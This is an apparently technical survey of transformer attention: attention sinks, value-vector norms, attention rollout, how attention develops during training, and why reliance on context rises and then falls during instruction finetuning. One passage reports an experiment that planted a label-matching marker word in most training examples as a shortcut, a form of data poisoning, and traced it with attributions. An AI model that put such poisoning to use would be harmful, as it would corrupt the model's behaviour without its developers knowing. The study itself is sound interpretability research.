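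Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, for positions where a head's function does not apply. In one layer 8 head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. In support, they also found that from layer 5 onwards the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight on the separator was very small. They doubted that the separator collects a summary of the text for other heads to read, because the separators put more than 90% of their own attention on themselves and each other.

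That gradient is g·v_k, as in the single-head derivation, so it is small whenever the value vector is short, regardless of the attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of α_j v_j, not by α_j alone, where v_j is the value vector after the head's final matrix is applied. In the BERT head where the lengths of v_j varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Suppose such a head gives the separator a weight of 0.80 and its vector has length 1, while "not" has a weight of 0.15 and a vector of length 12. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.8, and "not" contributes one of length 1.8, more than twice as long, despite having less than a fifth of the weight.

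The difference also appears with ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words tend to have short vectors (the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75), whereas attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was (0.06). A heat map of weights alone will therefore tend to overstate the role of common words. They also used attention in a German-to-English translation system to match each English word to a German one. Compared with human alignments, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% when they used weights and 25.0% when they used lengths. Agreement with people doesn't guarantee faithfulness, but the human alignments are a standard that doesn't come from the model.

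*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used algebra to show that a head's attention weights can vary without changing its output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so with 128 tokens the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions, as long as they stay positive. This is stronger than the result for the 2019 classifiers, which concerned only the prediction. When Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, the peak at the separator in the middle layers disappeared, as one would expect if the separator's value vectors are close to zero. The remaining weights, which they call effective attention, can be negative, so they are harder to read as shares.

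Measuring a contribution by its length can also mislead, because length leaves out direction. In the earlier example with "Lyon" and a full stop, one training step lowered the full stop's weight from 0.80 to 0.74 and moved its value from (0, 1) to (0.4, 1). The length of its contribution stayed at 0.80, but the contribution to the first entry, which helps the model answer, rose from 0 to 0.30. Two long contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues measured only pretrained BERT, so their result makes it likely, but does not prove, that the separator also contributed little in the finetuned models of Kovaleva and colleagues.

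A token's attention weight matters even when its value vector is short, because the weight affects how strongly the head adds the other tokens' values. If the separator has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, removing it and rescaling the other weights makes the head's output ten times as long. The gradient that Clark and colleagues computed doesn't capture this effect, because it describes a change in one weight while the others stay fixed, which the softmax never allows.

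### The opening token as an attention sink

Language models that generate text from left to right also concentrate attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. It sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), even when it only marks the start of the text. The usual explanation is that attending to it serves as a no-op, as with BERT's separator, and that the first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

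The opening token is also the only one that attends solely to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while other positions get a mixture of value vectors. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) argues that this lack of mixing in the early layers helps make the first position a sink, whichever token occupies it. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that attention to the first token is low in the initial layers, then jumps at around layer 2, as does the length of that token's vector. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) cites work in which early tokens attract heavy attention while their value vectors, by contrast, stay short.

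The opening token cannot attend to the rest of the prompt, so its vector contains no information about what follows. If a model gives 40% of its attention to the start marker while answering a question about a contract, that 40% carries nothing from the contract. The sink may still affect the answer. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites both work that treats the sink as a no-op regulating how much tokens mix and a more recent analysis in which it encodes global information that shapes the output. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a vector that is the same for every prompt can still be useful.

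The size of the sink also depends on the model's design. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists several changes to attention that reduce the sink, including gates and clipping. Differences in raw attention weights between two models may therefore mostly reflect differences in their sinks.

### How layers mix tokens

Even when a head puts a large weight on an ordinary word with a long value vector, the weight shows only which position the head drew on. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to trace attention back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, first averages each layer's attention with a table in which every position attends only to itself, because a layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. It then multiplies the tables of successive layers.

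After "the key to the cabinets", a model has to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose that in layer 1 "cabinets" gives 0.8 of its attention to "key" and 0.2 to itself, while "key" and the empty verb position attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the verb position gives 0.9 to "cabinets" and 0.1 to "key", so the raw weight on "cabinets" is nine times the weight on "key". Rollout halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the weight each position gives itself. In layer 2, the verb position then gives 0.45 to "cabinets", 0.05 to "key" and 0.5 to itself. In layer 1, "cabinets" gives 0.4 to "key" and 0.6 to itself. Across both layers, the verb position draws nearly equal amounts from the two words, with 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 from "cabinets" and 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23 from "key".

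Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on this task with a six-layer transformer. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this change with their ranking by the classification token's attention. For raw attention, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. A variant treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each word to the classification token. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer and better in the middle layers.

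The improvement almost disappeared on a finetuned model. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients on 100 examples for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, finetuned on film reviews. No method had a correlation above 0.14 in any layer they list. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared rollout only with raw attention and had not used a benchmark whose relevance labels were independent of the model. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so a word with a short vector counts as much as any other.

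The mixing is considerable but not total. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each position in BERT. A position's own word contributed steadily less with depth, though it usually remained the largest single contributor, and most of the rest came from nearby words. The word labeling a column of a heat map is therefore a fair guide to what that position represents in the early layers, but a poor one in later layers. The last two layers, where Kovaleva and colleagues saw the largest changes, are also where positions retain the least information about their original words.

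### A search ranker, noisy data and a planted word

Newer work accounts for these problems to varying degrees. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B finetuned with LoRA to score how relevant a document is to a search query. They excluded the opening token and measured the share of each head's remaining attention that went to certain pairs of tokens, across 1,000 queries with a relevant document.

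The clearest change was a rise in attention from document tokens to query tokens in layers 8 to 22. The query comes first in the input, so query tokens cannot attend to document tokens. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in later layers. Attention between identical words generally fell from layer 11 onwards, except in the last layer.

Part of the fall in attention between identical words may come from tokens attending less to themselves, because a token that attends to itself also counts as a pair of identical words. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that the ranker learned to stop matching words. Perlman and colleagues also tracked attention from document tokens to the same word in the query. The more this attention grew in a group of layers, the more finetuning attention in that group tended to help the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.92. For identical words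 in general, the correlation was only 0.37.

To measure how much the attention changes in different layers helped, Perlman and colleagues kept the LoRA changes to attention in six neighbouring layers at a time and restored the original attention matrices everywhere else. Finetuning had raised ranking quality from 0.199 to 0.911 on a scale up to 1, and six-layer windows within layers 10 to 18 recovered more than half of that gain. The test doesn't isolate attention, because all these models kept the LoRA changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention, so part of the recovered gain comes from those changes. The model's 32 layers also give only 27 windows, each sharing five of its six layers with the next, so the correlations rest on far fewer than 27 independent observations. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational, which seems right.

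Finetuning can also change a model's performance greatly while barely affecting its attention. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on clean data and on data with deliberate errors, then compared the attention of the resulting models. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy on restaurant and business reviews fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. Flipped labels usually changed attention more than spelling or grammar mistakes did, but the differences in attention were very small for every model and task. In the two smaller models, these differences were mostly in the initial layers, not the last ones.

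Attention may change little under label noise because flipping a label changes the answer the model should give but not the words that reveal the reviewer's opinion. The study compares two finetuned models with each other, and both could differ greatly from the pretrained one. Its figures average over all heads and positions, which would hide a large change in a few heads. The paper suggests that noise mainly changes the feed-forward layers. However, changes in the value vectors would also fit the measurements, because the study compares attention weights and whole hidden states but not the values separately.

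Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked attributions instead of attention. A word's attribution combines its input vector with the gradient of the correct label's score, so it covers every route from the word to the answer, including the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Dhayalkar finetuned DistilBERT and MiniLM, both small models, for five epochs (passes through the training data) on two classification tasks. After each epoch, he converted the attributions into shares that sum to 1 and measured how much the ranking of words had changed since the previous epoch.

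By Dhayalkar's definition, the ranking stabilised at epoch 3 in every setting, but the definition nearly guarantees this. Five epochs give four measurements of change, and a model counts as stable from the first epoch at which the average of two successive measurements is no higher than the median of all four. If the changes shrink steadily, as in 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first two always average more than the median, while the middle two, which begin at epoch 3, average exactly the median (here 0.25). The model therefore counts as stable from epoch 3.

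The experiment with a planted shortcut is more informative. Dhayalkar began 80% of the training examples with a marker word that matched the correct label and left the validation examples clean. The marker's share of the attribution grew and peaked near epoch 3. Validation accuracy stayed high, though its peak was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than after training without the marker. Someone with only the contaminated data could not have made that comparison and would have seen a model that was right 85% to 91% of the time. Dhayalkar did not measure attention, so it is unclear whether a heat map would also have revealed the marker. The experiment also did not include examples in which the marker contradicted the text, which would have shown directly how often the model followed the marker.

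## Two-stage learning of attention in a single-head translation model

If a word predicts the answer on its own, like the marker that Dhayalkar planted, a model can learn this association before it gives the word any special attention. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* that attention usually develops in this order. While the attention weights are still close to uniform, a translation model learns which output words tend to accompany each input word. Only then does attention move to the input word that predicts the correct output.

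The model uses LSTMs rather than a transformer. An encoder turns the source sentence into one hidden state per word, and a decoder computes one set of attention weights over these states for each word of the translation. The encoder's hidden states serve as the values, as they did in the 2019 text classifiers.

### Why attention scores get no useful signal at first

The order follows from the gradient on an attention score. Suppose the layer after attention is linear, and let γ_j(o) be the number that input word j would contribute to output word o if it had all the attention. The model adds these numbers up with weights α_j and converts the totals into probabilities p_o. If y is the correct output, then

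u_j = γ_j(y) − Σ_o p_o γ_j(o)

measures how strongly word j favours the correct output over the model's current guesses. The earlier gradient formula becomes

−∂L/∂s_j = α_j (u_j − Σ_k α_k u_k)

so the score of word j rises when that word favours the correct output more than the current mixture does. In an untrained model the γ's are random, and the word with the highest u_j is no more likely than any other to be the one that the output translates. The pushes on the scores from different sentences mostly cancel. The γ's themselves get a consistent push from the start, because under uniform attention every input word contributes to every output.

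Snell and colleagues calculated this push for a simplified model that averages the vectors of all input words and ignores their order. If the vectors have many entries, γ_i(o) initially grows at the rate

2 [C(i, o) − average of C(i, o′) over all output words o′]

Here C(i, o) is a weighted co-occurrence count that grows by 1/L each time i and o appear in the same sentence pair, where L is the length of the input. IBM Model 1, a translation algorithm from 1993, starts from the same table of counts.

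One example is a corpus of two pairs, "rotes Haus" with "red house" and "rotes Auto" with "red car". The counts for "rotes" are 1 with "red" and 0.5 with each of "house" and "car", so its rates are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The counts for "Haus" are 0.5 with each of "red" and "house" and 0 with "car", so its rates are +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. Because "Haus" has the same rate for "red" and "house", its rates alone don't distinguish them. But the attention gradient compares the input words' rates for the correct output word. When that word is "red", "rotes" has the higher rate (0.67 against 0.33), and when it is "house", "Haus" does (0.33 against −0.33). Attention therefore starts moving to the right input word in both cases.

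How sharply do the stages separate? Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a task in which the target is a fixed linear function of the last of T tokens, each with d entries. Under their assumptions, two quantities describe the whole model. One, w, measures how far the output weights have aligned with the correct function, and the other, a, is the lead of the last token's attention score over the rest. Near the start of training,

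dw/dt = (1 + a)/τ and da/dt = w/τ, with τ = T√d

The output-weight variable w and the attention variable a both start at zero, and a cannot grow until w has. In the solution, w grows in proportion to t and a in proportion to t². At t = τ/10, w is about 0.1 and a is only 0.005. Attention therefore develops later than the output weights, but it starts growing before they finish learning. Growth in each variable also speeds up the other, which produces a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

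The plateau lasts longer with longer sequences, and repeating the relevant token B times in each sequence shortens the plateau by roughly a factor of B. Zucchet and colleagues saw similar plateaus in two-layer transformers with four heads per layer, although their duration depended less on T and more on d than the theory predicts.

### Evidence from translation and copying

To measure what the translation model had learned about individual words, Snell and colleagues computed the probability it would give the correct output if all attention went to one input position. They trained one copy of the model normally and another with its attention frozen at uniform. They then checked how often the normal copy's most-attended position was in the top 5% of positions by this probability in the uniform-attention copy. This happened 31% of the time for English image captions translated into German and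 36% for German talks translated into English, compared with 7% by chance in both cases.

These sentences are short (a typical caption has about 14 tokens), so a position in the top 5% is usually the single best one, which makes the test demanding. But even when Snell and colleagues took the frozen model from the point in training where agreement peaked, the two rankings were only weakly correlated over whole sentences, with a Kendall's τ of 0.08 for the captions. Word knowledge learned without attention predicts part of where attention will go, but probably not most of it.

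They also tried the reverse on text classifiers, training only the attention layer and freezing everything else at random values. On IMDB reviews, the resulting attention agreed with a normal model's in 9% of cases, compared with 53% for word knowledge learned under uniform attention. The gap was small on SST, a dataset of film-review sentences (14% against 20%, with 8% expected by chance). Wen and colleagues had frozen hidden states that were already trained, and a new attention layer found the informative ones. Attention can apparently learn from frozen values if they are informative.

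In one experiment, the model had to copy its input, which looks like a trivial task. When every input was a permutation of the same 40 words, each word occurred equally often with every output, so all the rates in the formula were zero and the co-occurrence table held no information. The model failed to learn from some of the 20 random starts. When each input was instead 40 random words from a vocabulary of 60, the model learned to copy every time, within 300 steps. A word missing from the input was then also missing from the output, which is enough to reveal which words correspond. One member of the team had expected the model to learn the permutation task every time, so the theory's prediction wasn't obvious in advance.

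Mixing permutations of two separate sets of 40 words also caused failures. Co-occurrence then shows which set a word belongs to, but not which word in that set it should produce.

Some runs did learn to copy permutations, so co-occurrence isn't strictly necessary. The initial attention weights are never exactly uniform, and a lucky start may be enough for the model to learn. Snell and colleagues sorted initial attention parameters by whether they led a single head to succeed, then used them to initialize models with eight heads. These models usually failed when all eight heads had bad starts but usually learned when one had a good start. One head is enough to express copying, so the extra heads helped by providing more chances of a good start.

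Learning what each word predicts isn't enough either. Snell and colleagues trained the model to output its input in a fixed scrambled order, again with 40 words from a vocabulary of 60. Co-occurrence is as informative here as in ordinary copying, but the model always failed. This is because an LSTM learns attention that moves steadily from left to right much more easily than attention that jumps around.

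The theory also assumes that information about a word stays at that word's position. Snell and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to detect a keyword in a sequence of 40 words, with attention frozen at uniform. Early in training, the state at the keyword was the best evidence that the keyword was present. After long training, the state at the end of the sequence was better evidence, because the recurrent network had carried the information there, much as happened with the pronouns' information in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues. If attention developed that late, it could settle on the last word and the classifier could still detect the keyword.

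Even with local information, the position that best predicts the correct output on its own isn't always the best one to attend to. Suppose three positions contribute (0, 0, 0), (0, −10, 5) and (0, 5, −10) to the logits of three possible outputs, and the first output is correct. The first position alone gives it a probability of 0.33, and each of the others gives it less than 0.01. But the errors of the other two cancel when they are mixed equally, which gives (0, −2.5, −2.5) and a probability of 0.86. Snell and colleagues, who constructed this example, think such cases are rare in real data.

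### How general the order is

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, found that a one-layer transformer learned in two stages when trained to fill in masked words. The training documents were artificial, each mixing a few topics with their own vocabularies. For about the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the query and key matrices stayed near zero, which kept attention almost uniform. From step 400 to step 1,000, the query and key matrices grew and the size of the value matrix levelled off. A four-layer model trained on Wikipedia went through roughly the same two stages, with the second starting at about step 100.

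Li and colleagues give a different reason for the delay. A score is the product of a query and a key, so the gradient on the key matrix is proportional to the query matrix, and vice versa. If both matrices start near zero, both gradients are tiny, however informative the values are. The gradient on the value matrix instead contains the attention weights, which always sum to 1. This part of the delay depends on how the model is initialised, and Li and colleagues say that training usually isn't visibly two-stage under common default settings. Learning attention also helps little on their task, where a model with uniform attention and a trained value matrix had only a slightly higher loss than a fully trained one.

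### A cycle of focus and dilution

*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer sequence of stages. The training text comes from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. The next token either repeats the current one or comes from a fixed distribution dominated by one frequent token. The model has one layer and one head, with no layer normalisation, and all its weights start very small.

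The cycle begins with condensation, in which the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the attention layer, line up along one direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. Attention barely changes because its gradient vanishes at the start. Meanwhile, the model learns to predict tokens by their overall frequency.

Attention then grows. Since the embeddings differ only in length, the head can rank tokens only by length, and every token's attention focuses more on the frequent one.

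Dilution follows because the growing attention changes the embeddings. The frequent token's embedding and the rare tokens' embeddings move in opposite ways along the shared direction, and the rare tokens' embeddings shrink. A rare token with a short embedding produces small scores, so its attention spreads out again, while the frequent token keeps attending to itself.

At that point the model separates the frequent token from the others but treats the rare ones alike. Small differences in the rare tokens' frequencies eventually push their embeddings in a new direction, and the cycle restarts with the next most frequent token.

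Chen and colleagues prove results about each stage using approximations that hold near points where the gradient vanishes. The theory assumes continuous training on unlimited data and rare tokens with nearly equal frequencies, and the analysis of the new direction covers only three tokens. In a simulation with four tokens, whose frequencies were 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, every token's attention to the most frequent token rose between steps 350 and 550. It then fell for every token except the most frequent one. The simulation used the Adam optimizer and rare tokens with clearly unequal frequencies, so the pattern can appear when some of the theory's assumptions don't hold.

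The checks on real text are weaker. Chen and colleagues trained the same one-layer model on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple stories), and followed six tokens in each. In a WikiText probe ending in "continue", that token's attention first spread out, then concentrated on a whitespace token, spread out again, and finally settled on "continue". A TinyStories probe behaved similarly. The embeddings of even the most frequent tokens sometimes shrank, which they attribute to variation between batches. The experiments use the same model as the theory, so they test whether real text disrupts the cycle, but not whether a model with many layers and heads goes through it.

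### A task on which attention cannot go first

In the translation model and in Li and colleagues' transformer, attention happened to be learned later. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that this order is necessary for one simple task. The model reads a string of symbols from an alphabet of size d and decides whether it contains a particular target symbol, which the model can identify only from the training labels. It has an attention score and an output weight for each symbol, and it predicts the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. An ideal model puts nearly all its attention on the target whenever it is present, and its output weights are 2 for the target and 0 for every other symbol. Its prediction is then about +1 if the target is present and −1 if it is absent.

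Han and Ghoshdastidar consider training that starts with uniform attention and any output weights chosen without knowledge of the target. They prove that after one gradient step on attention, no amount of output training can bring the error close to zero for every possible target. If the initial output weights are all equal, moving attention between symbols does not change the model's output, so the attention gradient is zero. If the weights differ, the step shifts attention according to those arbitrary differences.

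Training the output weights for one step first fixes this. The target appears only in strings with a positive label, while every other symbol appears in strings with either label, so the target's output weight rises above the rest. One large step on the attention parameters then moves attention to the target, and further training of the output weights can make the error as small as desired.

Training only one part also fails. With attention fixed at uniform, a single target has an attention weight of 0.1 in a string of 10 symbols and 0.01 in a string of 100, and no output weight works for both lengths. Adding heads can help if each already attends to a different symbol, but this requires many heads.

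Han and Ghoshdastidar also compared training orders in experiments on six tasks. The table gives the test accuracy on four of them, averaged over 50 random starts.

| Training order | Contains one symbol | Contains both of two symbols | Same first and last symbol | Predict the next token from an earlier pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything together | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
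| Output only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained all parameters together on the one-symbol task, attention still lagged. The gap between attention to the target and attention to any other symbol reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127.

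The task with two required symbols is an exception, since training attention alone did about as well as the three-step order. That model had four heads with random output weights, so some heads probably favoured one of the targets from the start and gave attention a useful gradient. On the task about first and last symbols, the output weights were ahead only briefly when everything trained together, and attention settled before they did. Attention may therefore have less need to train second in wide models, which have many random starts. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and Kailkhura, 2024) also reports two phases of training on a related task, and Han and Ghoshdastidar describe the first as mainly training the output layer.

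### What changes when the values already work

Neither cause of the delay applies to most finetuning. A pretrained model's values already carry information about likely answers, so the u_j differ in meaningful ways as soon as finetuning starts. Its queries and keys are also far from zero. In the equations of Zucchet and colleagues, this corresponds to starting with w above zero, which makes a grow in proportion to time instead of time squared. Attention should therefore start changing immediately.

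A new output layer could bring the delay back. Researchers add an untrained layer to BERT for classification, and the gradient reaches every attention head through it. Until that layer has learned something about the classes, the gradient should push attention in partly arbitrary directions. This is an inference from the formula, and comparing attention only before and after finetuning can't confirm it. Instruction finetuning normally keeps the pretrained output layer, so the rise and fall in context reliance needs another explanation, which involves the mix of training examples.

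Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that finetuning only the attention or only the output layer may be fundamentally limited. Their theorems support this only weakly, because they assume that the untrained layer is fixed independently of the target, whereas pretraining gives that layer much relevant information. Their "output weights" also include the value matrix, so LoRA on the query and value matrices, a common choice, trains both the attention and the output weights as they define them.

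Late training may be a better guide to finetuning than early training. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out that value updates continue as long as there is error, even when the updates to attention scores have vanished. Agarwal and colleagues saw values keep improving after attention settled. They also found that a small model learned a Markov-chain task considerably faster when the values had a higher learning rate, and that it reached a similar final solution. A finetuned model whose attention already suits the task may therefore improve mainly through its values.

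One finetuning study does report attention that focuses and then spreads, *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues, 2025). The study used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B to summarise a text as a single vector, taken from the last token. The training rewarded similar vectors for texts with the same meaning. The best finetuned version scored 53.9% on a set of clustering tasks, up from 46.8% with the same prompt before finetuning.

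Roth and colleagues plotted the last token's attention for the sentence "a man is driving a car", placed inside a prompt asking which cluster it belongs to. Throughout training, most of the attention went to the last token itself. After about 100 steps, the remaining attention had moved from the words of the surrounding prompt to "man", "driving" and "car". In a checkpoint trained for much longer, the remaining attention was spread more evenly, and they say that performance had declined.

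This evidence is thin because the plot covers only one sentence and one layer. Roth and colleagues say they checked other sentences but give no figures for them, and they don't test whether the spread caused the decline. The paper also dates the spread to 2,500 steps in the text but 20,000 in the caption, which matters because some of their runs were still reaching their best performance between 500 and 2,500 steps. The pattern only superficially resembles the cycle of Chen and colleagues, since attention in that cycle first concentrates on the most frequent tokens, such as whitespace, while here it moved to the words that carry the meaning.

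## Reliance on context rises and then falls during instruction finetuning

A rise and fall is much better documented in models' answers to questions than in the attention that Roth and colleagues plotted. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested language models repeatedly during instruction finetuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Each test was a knowledge conflict, a prompt whose context (text in the prompt that the model can draw on) contradicts the model's parametric knowledge (what it can recall from its weights).

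Context reliance is how often the model gives the context's answer in such a conflict. It rose early in finetuning, as one would hope, since many instructions come with text the model has to use. It then fell while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Goyal and colleagues call this context-parametric inversion.

### Models, training data and conflict tests

Goyal and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B for up to two epochs, using three public instruction datasets: TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. They tracked ordinary progress with four benchmarks, GSM8k (mathematics), MMLU (general facts), ARC-Challenge (reasoning) and SQuAD (questions about a passage). They ignored GSM8k for models trained on Alpaca because that training doesn't improve GSM8k scores.

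Earlier conflict tests had known faults. Some used software to replace a name in a real article, but the software missed some occurrences, so the passage contradicted itself. In others, a language model wrote the false passage and usually put the answer near the beginning, where it was easy to find. Goyal and colleagues built two tests to avoid these faults and took a third from an existing benchmark.

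The first test, CF_Bio, uses biographies of 500 real people. The biographies have a similar structure, so a simple program can reliably swap names and other details. In one altered biography, Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the "Mona Lisa", and the model is asked who painted it. A model relying on the context would answer Fermi, while one relying on memory would answer Leonardo da Vinci.

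CF_World_Facts has 400 questions about ChatGPT-generated passages describing fictional world events. The answers appear at different positions in the passages. A hypothetical passage might describe a Portuguese crew making the first Moon landing, and the question would be which country landed there first.

Prompts in CF_Quotes instruct the model to give a famous saying the wrong ending. One prompt requests a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model writes "heavy" if it follows the instruction and "fonder" if it follows its memory.

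The quotations help interpret the other two tests. A model that writes "fonder" in response to the prompt about absence has failed to do what the user asked, because the prompt contains only a request and no falsehood to reject. A fall on the biographies alone could mean that the model has become better at rejecting falsehoods, since someone who asks about the "Mona Lisa" may be better served by the true answer.

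Goyal and colleagues checked whether each response contained the context's answer and, separately, whether it contained the factual answer. A response can contain both or neither, so the two scores don't have to add up to 100%. Part of the early rise in measured reliance on context could therefore come from the model learning to answer directly, which a pretrained model often fails to do.

### How far context reliance rises and falls

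When Llama-2-7B trained on TULU, its context reliance on the invented world facts rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. On the quotations it rose from 40% to 70% before declining, and the biographies showed a similar pattern. In the paper's opening example, also with Llama-2-7B, context reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. Goyal and colleagues found a rise and fall with all three datasets and all three model families.

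In that last example, the model ended up relying on context slightly more than before finetuning, so the loss is large only relative to the peak. Goyal and colleagues subtitled the conference version "Why Instruction Finetuning May Not Actually Improve Context Reliance", which describes these numbers better than "Can Worsen", the wording in a preprint.

The average benchmark score kept improving long after context reliance had peaked. The average includes SQuAD, which asks for answers from a passage, but SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, so a model can get a question right either by reading or by remembering. A developer who picked the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best benchmark scores would probably pick one well past the peak in context reliance, without being able to tell from the scores.

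### Four other explanations

Overfitting is unlikely to explain why context reliance on the quotations fell. The reliance peaked well before the end of the first epoch, when the model had not yet seen any example twice, and the benchmark scores were still improving at that point.

A second possible explanation for the fall is forgetting, since finetuning for one skill often damages unrelated ones. Goyal and colleagues argue that forgetting would produce a steady decline, whereas context reliance first rose. This rules out only the simplest form of forgetting. A model could quickly learn to answer the question it is given while slowly losing the ability to use unexpected text, which would also produce a rise and then a fall. Better evidence against forgetting is that the fall almost disappears when certain examples are removed from the training data.

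Context reliance still dropped when Goyal and colleagues explicitly instructed the model to prefer the context to its own knowledge, so unclear instructions don't seem to fully explain the drop.

They then tested whether the model had memorised facts from the finetuning data that overlapped with the test. For this and the remaining experiments they mostly finetuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, and they added a test called CF_Capitals, which asks, for example, for the capital of France after a false history suggesting that it is Lyon. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals, so finetuning could be strengthening the facts that the test contradicts. When they removed those examples, context reliance on CF_Capitals still rose and then fell, so the model had come to rely more on its memory even for facts that finetuning did not cover.

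A shortage of examples with context does not fully explain the fall in context reliance either. Most Alpaca instructions have no accompanying text, and these could teach the model to answer from memory. But when Goyal and colleagues kept only the examples that include a context, about 30% of the dataset, context reliance still fell. They also finetuned on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word, and context reliance on CF_Capitals again rose at first and then dropped.

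### Examples whose context the model could do without

The SQuAD result suggests that an example can include a context without teaching the model to use it. Goyal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of example by how well the model predicts the answer when the context is missing. For an instruction x and a target answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the perplexity without context is

exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

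This perplexity is very high in a context-critical example, such as a request to rank a team's players by a supplied table of scores, because the whole answer depends on the context. It is lower in a non-context-critical example because the model could largely do without the context. For instance, if the instruction asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and the context is an overview of his career, a model that has already learned the answer can give it without the overview.

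The context can also be redundant because earlier tokens of the answer contain the same information. During finetuning, the model predicts each answer token after seeing the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing). Suppose the instruction asks for the five top scorers from a given country, and only the context names the country. The model needs the context to predict the first player, but it can then infer the country from that player's name.

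For example, if each name is one token and the model, without the context, gives the first name a probability of 0.01 and each of the other four a probability of 0.4, the perplexity is about 5. If the model had to guess every name with a probability of 0.01, as it might with a table of invented scores, the perplexity would be 100. A person would say that the first question can't be answered without the context, but the model learns nothing about reading the context from the last four names in the answer.

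Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity without context and finetuned on the rest. Context reliance barely fell after its initial rise. When they removed the same share of SQuAD, context reliance didn't fall at all. Benchmark scores were lower than after training on all of Alpaca, as expected with less data.

This result is the strongest evidence in the paper about what causes the fall. The smaller amount of data can't easily explain the result, because keeping only the examples that include context discarded far more of Alpaca, and reliance on context still fell. The result also shows that training for longer doesn't inevitably cause the fall.

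The filter is rough, though, because perplexity without the context doesn't measure how much the context helps. A poem about a given topic is hard to predict with or without the topic, so it passes the filter even if the context makes little difference. Comparing perplexity with and without the context would measure the benefit directly. The 25% cut-off is also arbitrary, and the remaining examples presumably include many that the model could partly answer from memory. Removing only the most predictable quarter was still enough, so those examples probably cause most of the fall.

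By this definition, the same example can be context-critical for one model and not for another. A model that has never encountered Messi needs the overview of his career. Larger models remember more facts, so the context should be redundant in a larger share of any dataset's examples, and these models' reliance on context may be more likely to fall. Goyal and colleagues couldn't check this because they tested only models of about seven billion parameters. They explain the timing of the rise and fall by which kind of example has the larger gradient at each stage.

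### The attention curve

Goyal and colleagues also measured attention to the context while Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca, using the prompts from CF_World_Facts and averaging over all layers. This attention rose and then fell, as context reliance did.

Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion about whether the model stopped using the context because it stopped attending to it, since the layers of a deep network mix information between positions. If a head in a later layer retrieves the passage's answer from a position in the question, this is measured as attention away from the context.

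The curve also has the usual weaknesses of an average over layers, and a change in the attention sink alone could raise or lower it. Two curves that each rise once and then fall once will look related even if nothing connects them.

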